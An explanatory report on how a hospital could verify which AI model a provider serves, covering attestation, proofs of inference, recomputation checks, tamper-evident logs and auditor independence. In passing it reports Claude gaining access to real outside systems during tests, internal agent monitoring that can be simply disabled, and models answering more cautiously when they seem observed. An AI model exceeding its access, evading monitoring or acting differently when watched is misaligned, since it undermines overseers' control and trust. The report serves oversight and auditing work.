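Apple counts physical attackers among the threats to its servers. It photographs the servers' components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. Only servers that pass receive a certificate. Apple also hides users' identities from the machines that distribute requests, so that someone who broke into one server couldn't steer a chosen person's data to it. Hiding identities does little to stop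 a provider from substituting a cheaper model to save money, because the provider doesn't need to target particular users.

The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary reaches a similar judgement. It recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record physical attacks. It also says that reports from the chips alone are unlikely to be enough against a state that controls its own data centre. Researchers at the workshop discussed adding outside measurements, such as a data centre's power use. These measurements would be much too coarse to identify a checkpoint, but they could reveal undeclared computing.

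Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *EnclaveX* that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, may be able to access the contents of a protected virtual machine. The expected measurement should therefore cover the management software inside the virtual machine, and a reviewer should check which commands that software accepts. Schambach and colleagues also note that few studies have tested processor and GPU TEEs together end to end.

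### Models that don't fit on one server

In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues could still list the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit of confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid's tests a year later used eight at once. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight has

8 × 183 ≈ 1,460 gigabytes.

Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri uses a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on B200s in Google's cloud. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up 1,200 gigabytes and would fit on one server, with limited space for users' conversations. At two bytes per weight, it would need two servers.

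Spreading a model over several servers is much harder. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but the confidential mode blocks this on current hardware, so the data has to go through each machine's main processor and a slow encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour, and the standard they expect to remove it depends on hardware and drivers that were not yet available for their system. This fits the AViD summary's assessment in May 2026 that confidential computing was generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

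Many models that a hospital might use are far smaller. Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, ran on a single protected GPU with almost no loss of speed. For a model of that size, the main obstacle is that the provider may be unwilling to offer attestation. The hospital can require it in the contract and name the auditor who will publish the expected measurements.

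## Proving or recomputing a response

Attestation requires the hospital to trust the chip maker's keys and the data centre's physical security, but a cryptographic proof of inference does not. The provider sends a proof file with an answer, and the hospital's software can use it to verify that a particular set of weights produces that answer from the question, regardless of which machine ran the computation. Generating these proofs still takes far more computation than generating the answers. A method that takes less computation is for someone who has the weights to rerun a sample of the provider's computations and check whether the results match.

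### How a proof of inference works

Let w be the weights, x the complete input, including any system prompt, and y the answer. Write M(w, x) for the result of running the model. A zero-knowledge proof of inference takes four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment c to w.
2. The provider runs the model on x, obtains y, and keeps a record of the intermediate results.
3. From that record, the provider computes a proof that it knows weights w that match c and for which M(w, x) = y.
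4. The hospital runs a checking program on c, x, y and the proof. The program accepts or rejects without using w.

Completeness means that the program accepts whenever the provider has done all this correctly. Soundness means that if the statement in step 3 is false, anyone with a realistic amount of computing power has at most a negligible chance of making the program accept. Zero knowledge means that the hospital learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

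The usual tool is a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and complete in one message. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes one such system for machine learning and notes that these methods can hide the input and the architecture as well as the weights. The proof is a single file, so the hospital can keep it as evidence for a regulator. The check will fail if anyone has edited a word that the proof covers.

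It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider says that the product of A and B is C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The ordinary method of computing C takes about n³ multiplications. To check it, pick a random column r of n numbers and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

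which takes about 3n². For n = 5,000, that is about 1,700 times less work. If both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

The hospital can't run even this test, because B contains secret weights. Proof systems therefore use a related but more elaborate method, the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a claim about a whole product to a claim about a few values at a random point, and the provider then shows that those values are consistent with c. The provider gets the random numbers by hashing what it has already put in the proof, so it can't choose convenient ones. This requires exact arithmetic, so these systems usually convert the model's numbers to integers first.

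### FlashProve

The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary mentions that Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. The company released one, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists contributors from the universities EPFL and MIT and from StarkWare, a company that specialises in such proofs.

FlashProve was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Its work grows with the number of parameters used per token, not the total. The proof also has to show that the network picked the right experts, since a provider could otherwise run whichever ones it preferred.

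Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes for the commitment, and each 1,024-token request has its own proof of 18.78 megabytes. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. It doesn't require a GPU, so the hospital would not need special equipment.

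On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second. To reach that speed it handles 24 requests together, which takes about 223 seconds:

24 × 1,024 / 223 ≈ 110.

A single request takes about 58 seconds, at under 18 tokens a second. Larger batches help little. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, but according to the project's guide, that setting is unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

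### Which tokens, and which arithmetic

*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the technical report. The figure of 110 counts every token in the window, including the prompt, but each proof in the main test checked only the first output token. By that count, the system verified 24 output tokens in nearly four minutes. The researchers also tried checking every token of the reply and measured no difference in proving time. Counting only those reply tokens, the speed was 39.1 a second, or about 360 per request. The hospital should insist that every reply token be checked, because a cheap substitute will often begin its answer with the same word as the genuine model.

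For each token it checks, the proof shows that the committed model gave that token the highest score. This check assumes greedy decoding, in which the server always picks the highest-scoring token. Most services pick tokens at random, so many answers that did come from the committed model would contain tokens that fail the check. A proof could cover random choices if the random numbers were part of the input, but the published tests don't show how much computation that would add.

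The proof is also specific to one kind of arithmetic. The researchers converted public four-bit weights for Maverick into a model that calculates with integers, which gives the same result on every machine. A provider that answers customers with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes, will sometimes get a different most likely word when two words are nearly tied. It then can't prove its answer, even if it was honest. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve the integer version, and the hospital would want refusal tests of that version.

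The system prompt, question and answer together can be at most 1,024 tokens long, perhaps 750 English words. A doctor's question about one drug might fit, but a patient's history would not. The checking program also needs the exact input, so the provider would have to show the hospital its system prompt.

### What the computer-checked proofs guarantee

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It makes up about 95% of the public repository, nearly 400 megabytes, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

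Lean confirms that the protocol, as written in Lean, is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also confirms that one checking program, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. That program is slow, so people would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the C++ program is correct.

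Pogorelec explains that Anthropic warns of a larger gap. The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and the company doesn't promise that the three match. A computer can correctly verify a theorem about the wrong thing, so a person still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they match the paper's meaning.

Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. The hospital is still protected if the checking program is sound, because a faulty or dishonest prover might fail to produce an acceptable proof but couldn't get a false statement accepted. The provider is at more risk, since a fault in the prover could leak information about its weights. The design also relies on the strength of the hash function BLAKE2 and aims for 128-bit security, meaning that a forger should need around 2¹²⁸ steps. No known quantum algorithm would break the design,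 though one would break some older kinds of proof.

### What a proof costs

Anthropic says proving a response takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. 孙 reports measured figures of 72 times in a typical batch and 94 times at the heaviest load. Both compare proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads all the tokens of a request at once. Writing an answer one token at a time uses more GPU time per token than reading does, so the multiple should be lower for a request with a long answer. The comparison also used an eight-bit floating-point copy of Maverick on eight H100s, not the integer model.

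An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so the times are not a fair comparison, but the newer system's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, which is an advance regardless of hardware. *NANOZK* instead proves each layer of the network separately.

Waiting for a proof would make a chatbot unusable, so in FlashProve the provider sends the answer at once, and separate machines later repeat the computation from a full record to produce the proof. This can catch a provider that has been cheating to save money, but the proof comes too late to stop a doctor from reading an answer that an intruder has tampered with.

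Anthropic also suggests proving that a search found nothing. Before releasing a software patch, a company could prove that a named model had used a million tokens to look for flaws in it and reported none. At 110 tokens a second, that would take one H100 about two and a half hours. The proof would show that the search took place, but a reader would have to check the prompts to judge whether it was serious.

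### Recomputing instead of proving

An auditor who has the weights can instead feed the question and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass and look at what the model computes at each word. This takes about as much GPU time as prefill, a seventieth or less of what FlashProve needs. It works for any open model, and for a closed one if the provider gives the auditor access.

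Recomputing a response may not reproduce it, even when the provider is honest. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same request can produce different answers even when the server always picks the most likely word, and even on one's own hardware. One cause is the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 0.4 and 0.4 to 100. Adding them one at a time gives 100 each time, while adding them to each other first gives 0.8, and then 101. Small rounding differences like this occasionally change a word, and one changed word can change everything after it. An auditor who regenerated the answer and compared the texts would often accuse honest providers.

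*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the network's internal activity and allows for small errors. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes them from the text and accepts the response if nearly all the positions match and the values differ by no more than rounding could explain. In the paper's experiments, this method distinguished honest runs from runs with a changed model, prompt or precision without any mistakes, across several types of GPU.

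But the TOPLOC record depends only on the text and the weights, so it does not show how the words were chosen. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run the genuine model on it in one pass, and submit the activations from that pass. The record would be valid, and the provider would run only prefill on the genuine model, avoiding the slower work of generating the answer with it.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) close that gap in *DiFR* by checking the words themselves. The provider and the auditor use the same random seed. One standard way to draw a word at random is to give each candidate w the total

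ℓ(w)/T + g(w),

where ℓ(w) is the model's score for the word, T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and g(w) is a random number generated from the seed. The server picks the word with the highest total. Once everyone knows the seed, there is one correct word at each position, except when two totals are so close that rounding could reverse them. The auditor therefore measures how far the provider's word fell short of the best total. An honest provider will have a few tiny shortfalls, and a substitute will have many large ones. With 300 output tokens, the method told a four-bit copy from the correct model almost perfectly, and the provider had to record nothing extra. A second version, which compares compressed internal activity, needed only two tokens.

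TOPLOC and DiFR both require the auditor to have the weights. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, try to do without them by combining recomputation with proof. They object that proofs of exact inference force providers to run integer-only models, which are inefficient on modern GPUs, and FlashProve's speed does not remove that objection. Their provider keeps its ordinary floating-point service and proves something weaker, namely how far its results were from ideal ones:

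1. The provider commits to a full-precision version of the model.
2. While answering, it records its scores for the possible next words at each step, and commits to them.
3. If the auditor selects the answer, the provider runs the full-precision model along the same path, forcing it to make the same choice of word at every step. This keeps one small difference from sending the two runs in different directions.
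4. The provider proves the distances between the two sets of scores.

Write ℓᵢ for the recorded scores at step i and ℓᵢ* for the full-precision ones. The auditor looks at the distribution of

Dis(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*),

where Dis is a standard measure of distance. Ordinary rounding gives a stable pattern of small distances. A lower-precision copy spreads the distances out, and another model shifts them upwards. The method can also expose a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never produced, a fraud that leaves no trace in the visible answer.

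The prototype reduced throughput by about 1% or less. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a zero-knowledge proof or a TEE performs the last step, and with a TEE the hospital must again trust the chip maker. They also assume that the provider cheats only to save or make money, so their method isn't designed to detect a provider that spends extra computation to secretly substitute a politically slanted model.

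### How many responses to check

A provider that substitutes another model to save money has to do it often, so nobody needs to check every answer. Suppose it substitutes a share q of responses, and a check of a substituted response exposes it with probability d. Then n random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ.

A proof that covers every word has d close to 1, because another model would hardly ever write exactly the same answer. If the provider substitutes 1% of responses, 300 checks give

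1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks grows in proportion to 1/q, whereas the statistical tests of a hosted service needed samples in proportion to 1/q². The difference is enormous at low rates:

| Share substituted | Proved responses for a 95% chance of detection | One H100's time to prove them | Completions needed by the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 5 minutes | 25,000 |
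| 1% | 299 | About 46 minutes | 2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Nearly 8 hours | 250 million |

A weaker check has to be run on more responses. If each proof covers only the first word, and the substitute begins with the same word as the genuine model 80% of the time, d is 0.2 and the auditor needs about 1,500 checks instead of 300. In a more extreme example from Guo and colleagues, a method catches only 1% of bad responses. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks to detect a provider that cheats on 10% of requests. By the same formula, detecting cheating on 1% of requests would take about 30,000.

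The example assumes that the method never flags an honest response. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, 300 checks of an honest provider will raise at least one false alarm with the same 95% probability. A single failed check is strong evidence of dishonesty only when the check is exact, as with a proof. With methods that tolerate rounding, the auditor has to judge all the results together.

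The cost depends on how many requests the provider serves. Proving one in 1,000 at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time adds

72/1,000 to 94/1,000,

or about 7 to 9%. That's affordable, though hardly trivial for a business with thin margins. Recomputing one response in 1,000 would add about 0.1%. But one in 1,000 yields 300 checks only after 300,000 requests. If the hospital sends 60,000 a month, it would have to wait five months. Getting 300 checks in one month means proving one request in 200, which adds about 36 to 47% to the GPU time for the hospital's own requests. The provider could spread the checks over all its customers instead, and 300 would then be plenty each day. That would reveal a general policy of substitution much faster than it would reveal one aimed at a single hospital.

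On the hospital's side, 300 proofs come to 5.6 gigabytes and take about an hour and a half to check.

### Committing before the draw

As with the saved requests in outside testing, the hospital must randomly choose which responses to check only after it has received them. Otherwise, the provider could run the genuine model only for the responses it knew would be checked.

Even then, the provider may be able to adjust its records. With DiFR, a provider that picks the seed after the draw can search for one that makes the genuine model produce the substitute's answer. For a one-word answer that the genuine model would give one time in five, this takes about five tries, but the search soon becomes impractical for longer answers. With IMMACULATE, the provider could run the genuine model over a substitute's answer and submit those scores as its own. If a regulator draws from the provider's log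 instead of the hospital's copies, the provider could replace a selected entry with a new, genuine one.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to its records before the hospital chooses which ones to check. For each response, the provider hashes the request, the answer, the settings, the seed and any recorded scores, together with a random number. At the end of each day, it combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and sends the hospital the root. The hospital then draws its sample, and the provider has to produce records that match the root. The hospital should also supply the seed, or a random number that goes into it. A provider could still run the genuine model over every substituted answer before committing, but this would reduce what it saves by substituting. A FlashProve proof leaves the provider less to adjust, because the hospital already has the question, the answer and the commitment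 to the weights.

Missing records have to count as failures. If 1% of responses come from a substitute model, a sample of 300 contains about three of those responses. If the contract excuses 1% of proofs as lost to technical faults, the provider could claim that the proofs for those three were lost.

### Which weights lie behind the commitment

A valid proof links an answer to the commitment c, but the provider made c. The auditor's list of approved versions contains R₃, the root hash of the compressed June files, while FlashProve's commitment is a different value computed from an integer version of a model. Someone independent has to confirm that this integer version was made from the R₃ files. The auditor could convert the files, watch the 39-minute commitment step, test the integer version as carefully as any other compressed copy, and then add c to the list.

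If the provider won't let an auditor near its files, it could prove the test results instead. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, the provider runs the committed model on a set of test inputs and proves that the model's private weights achieved the stated score. Anyone can confirm that the score and the June answers belong to the same c. However, the inputs are public, so a provider could have trained its model on them. The method also requires a score that a machine can compute, and it often takes a doctor to judge whether a medical answer is dangerous.

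*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers register commitments to all their checkpoints, and to the software around the models, with at least one independent governing body. Developers could then not invent a convenient checkpoint after an incident, but the body would still need to know which checkpoints had been tested.

Proving or recomputing a response does not make the model safe. A proof can be just as valid for weights with a backdoor, or for a copy that stopped refusing dangerous requests when the provider compressed it. If the assistant recommends a fatal dose, a valid proof will show that the recommendation came from the committed model.

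## Outside auditors and the logs they rely on

A hash, an attestation report or a proof of inference describes one set of files or one answer. To decide whether the March audit still covers the hospital's assistant in June, someone has to find out what the auditor tested, what the provider changed afterwards, who approved each change and when each change reached the doctors. The provider's audit log should contain this history, and an outside auditor can check the log against evidence that the provider doesn't control.

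### A log from March to June

The auditor's list of approved versions shows which weights the provider may run. The log shows which ones it did run. The main entries might look like this, where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the root hashes of the three versions of the main model:

| Date | Event | Contents of the entry | Who else has evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Audit | R₁, hashes of the system prompt and settings, the tests and their results | The auditor |
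| 9 April | Fine-tuning run | R₁ as the parent, a hash of the clinical data, the code and settings, GPU hours, R₂ as the result | The cloud company that billed for the GPUs |
| 14 April | Approval | The approver's name and the test results for R₂ | Whoever ran the tests |
| 15 April, 02:00 | Deployment | The servers on which R₂ replaced R₁ | The hospital, from its saved answers |
| 6 May | Compression and deployment | R₂ as the parent, the software build, R₃ as the result, new refusal tests, the time of the switch | Anyone with the R₂ files who repeats the compression |
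| 20 May | New system prompt | Hashes of the old and new text, the reason, the approver | The hospital, from its saved answers |
| 3 June | Router | The routing rule and the second model's root | The hospital, from its saved answers |

Suppose a doctor receives dangerous advice at 14:20 on 9 June. The deployment entries show which models were running, but a router chose between them, so the auditor also needs a record of which one handled that request. The provider can log a hash of each question and answer alongside the root of the model that produced the answer, which keeps patients' details out of the log. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher from RAND led a discussion on logging inputs and outputs completely enough for someone to sample and recompute them later.

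The approval entries matter as much as the hashes. If the entry for 14 April lists only tests of medical knowledge, nobody checked whether R₂ still refused dangerous requests, and the March result stopped applying at 02:00 on 15 April.

### Events missing from the log

The provider can make tampering detectable by chaining the entries with hashes, as a transparency log does, and sending the newest hash to the hospital every night. If someone rewrites the April entry in September, the later hashes will no longer match the hospital's copies.

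Suppose that on 25 May the provider fine-tunes the model again, serves the new version for nine days, switches back to R₃ and logs none of this. Every value in the chain would still match, because tamper evidence only reveals changes to entries that were logged.

Outside copies help with omissions in one way, by forcing the provider to decide in May whether to leave out the extra run, before it knows whether a patient will come to harm. If it adds the entry in September, the nightly copies will show that it was four months late. Several customers should hold copies and compare them, since a provider could otherwise keep a different log for each.

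Cross-checks compare a log with records that someone else made. If the hospital sent 60,000 requests in June, the log should contain 60,000. If the cloud company billed for 10,000 GPU hours in May and the logged jobs account for 9,400, the auditor can ask about the other 600. This accounting is better at exposing large training runs than small ones, because a fine-tuning run of a few dozen hours could be mistaken for ordinary waste. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend this kind of accounting but call it technically challenging, and they expect auditors in less thorough audits to take claims about computing on trust. They also recommend protecting and paying whistleblowers, who may be the only source for an event that left no other trace.

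Records can also be incomplete when nobody is hiding anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff assembling files for METR found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

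The missing transcripts existed all along but were not on the company's list of relevant ones. An auditor sampling at random from that list could never have found the fourth incident, so auditors need to sample from everything the company holds. The wider scan is only partly reassuring, because a scan that misses 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and because Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models.

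Spot inspections catch some of what other checks miss. An inspector who arrives unannounced can hash the files on a running server and compare the result with the latest deployment entry. If an unlogged version ran on 10% of days, four visits on random days would have a 34% chance of including a day when it ran, and twelve visits would have a 72% chance. The inspector has to reach the server before anyone can swap the files, which is easier if the server produces attestation reports.

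### Four levels of assurance

Few audits will include all these checks, so readers need to know which ones the auditor made. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Achievable already |
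| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
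| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break the cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A single hospital couldn't pay that, so many customers would have to rely on the same audit.

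Audits at the first two levels can uncover mistakes and negligence but probably not fraud. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. The suggested method uses a statistical signature of the model's behaviour, so it has the weaknesses of outside testing, including the risk that providers may recognise the test.

It would help the hospital more if audit findings came with explicit conditions and lapsed when one of them failed. The March audit could have stated that its results held only for R₁ with a named system prompt and no router. The findings would then have lapsed automatically with the deployment entry of 15 April, and the hospital would have known that day instead of asking in June.

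Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would gain work if companies adopted its proposals. That doesn't make its levels wrong, and the paper openly describes what each level would miss, but its readiness dates are guesses by people who want the investment to happen.

### Results for a version nobody bought

Evaluators often test a checkpoint other than the one customers get, as SecureBio did with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Similarly, Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 running without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company adds to released models. The transcripts are good evidence of what that version did, but someone would have to repeat the test on the released model to learn whether it would do the same.

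An outside review can also lag behind the models a company releases. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which the company used only internally. METR published its second review of the report on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. On release day, METR's latest review of the report therefore described models from nearly four months earlier.

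Sometimes deployments differ in their settings rather than their checkpoint. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the same document's disclosure that the filters were off for eleven months of contractors' exchanges with the company's models. An evaluator who tested only the public service during those months would have seen no sign of this, but a complete log of filter settings would have shown it.

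Testing unreleased versions is still worthwhile. Evaluators have to start before the release for their findings to influence it, and they need versions without safeguards to learn what could happen if the safeguards fail. The remedy is to publish the root hash and settings with each result, then repeat a small set of the tests on the version customers receive.

### METR's review of a claim that risk was low

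METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best recent test of what an outside auditor can add to a developer's own statement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes.

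In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the document, and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators also interviewed staff and received written answers to their questions.

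METR's best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR rejected much of Anthropic's case, describing the document as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. This matters because an argument from limited capabilities will no longer hold once a much more capable model appears.

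The public version discloses that monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents misses some of their activity and can be disabled in simple ways. After reading the withheld examples, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (Jurkovic et al.). According to ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That reason is sensible, but the redactions still gave outsiders too favourable a view of the monitoring.

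A review based on one company document can expose bad reasoning, and sometimes bad arithmetic, but it cannot show that the facts in the document are true. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier claim by Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Those tests made METR's agreement much more valuable than a second reading of the company's argument would have been.

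METR had more access when it reviewed a different section of the August document, and its verdict was more critical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two sections cover different risks, so access may not explain why the verdicts differ.

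Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is a strong objection to treating "risk is low" as an auditable statement, but it has much less force against the hospital's question, because the files on the server either have the root R₃ or they don't, and refusal tests can have a fixed set of prompts and a fixed pass mark.

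### Who controls the auditor

Financial auditors have had more than a century to learn how to check companies that resist scrutiny, and audits still fail. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation.

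Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can fail by accepting the wrong evidence. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. For several years its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. Someone auditing an AI model makes the same mistake if they copy a checkpoint hash from the provider's log instead of hashing the files on the server.

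Anthropic chose METR, and Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given. METR does not have Andersen's problem with fees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. But the assessment had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, and Gyges considers METR too thinly staffed to be a real check.

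Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. Staff also move between AI companies and auditors. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), a researcher who left Anthropic two weeks earlier announces a move to METR. Such a person knows where to look for problems, but may also have to judge the work of recent colleagues. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before moves in either direction.

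Since October, a METR team has had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members have company hardware and office space. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), the law professor Lilian Edwards calls embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, shares this worry. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. That access probably requires some closeness to employees. So far METR's published criticisms don't look like the work of a captured auditor, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to write.

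The auditor should also choose the samples. Chiodo wants auditors to observe models that don't seem to detect an audit, and some evidence suggests this matters. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that frontier models gave more cautious answers on the same tasks when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, though the average effects were small. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. The hospital needs both random samples, to show how the assistant treats its doctors, and deliberate tests, to look for dangers that haven't come up yet.

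Control over publication is the last way to weaken an audit. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review of misalignment risk. It made no redactions, and METR disclosed both facts. A single veto does less damage than one might think, because a favourable review would have appeared either way. The danger is much greater if a company can quietly hire several auditors. Suppose an auditor approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. One approval then triples the odds that a model is safe:

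0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

If the company hires five such auditors, whose errors are independent, and publishes only an approval, it will almost always have one to publish for a safe model. For an unsafe model it will have one with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

so the published approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Companies could prevent this suspicion by announcing each audit in a public log before it begins.

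Under METR's newer terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬. The company may still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR used that right in November, when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of the company's research.

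*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what such access can reveal. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to 2, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

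### Secrets, security and delay

Developers have fair reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the company's safety information would help malicious people, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry one company's methods to another.

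Other industries carry out audits despite similar risks. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study the confidential files in a closed environment and report only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI, along with monitored laptops, work on the developer's premises, and dividing an audit so that no one person sees everything. These measures protect secrets from the public but leave open who decides what counts as a secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this limit will be respected, and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". A second auditor or a regulator who sees the full text could check whether each redaction was justified.

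Confidential auditing runs the tests inside protected hardware, as in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, so the auditor and the developer have to reveal less to each other. Keeping the test questions secret also stops the developer from training the model to pass. OpenMined, which builds software for this, has tried its system with Anthropic and the UK's AISI on NVIDIA H100 chips, though only with small models that were not in production. The method works best for tests written in advance. It doesn't replace interviewing the engineer who approved a fine-tuning run, or searching files for something nobody thought to ask about.

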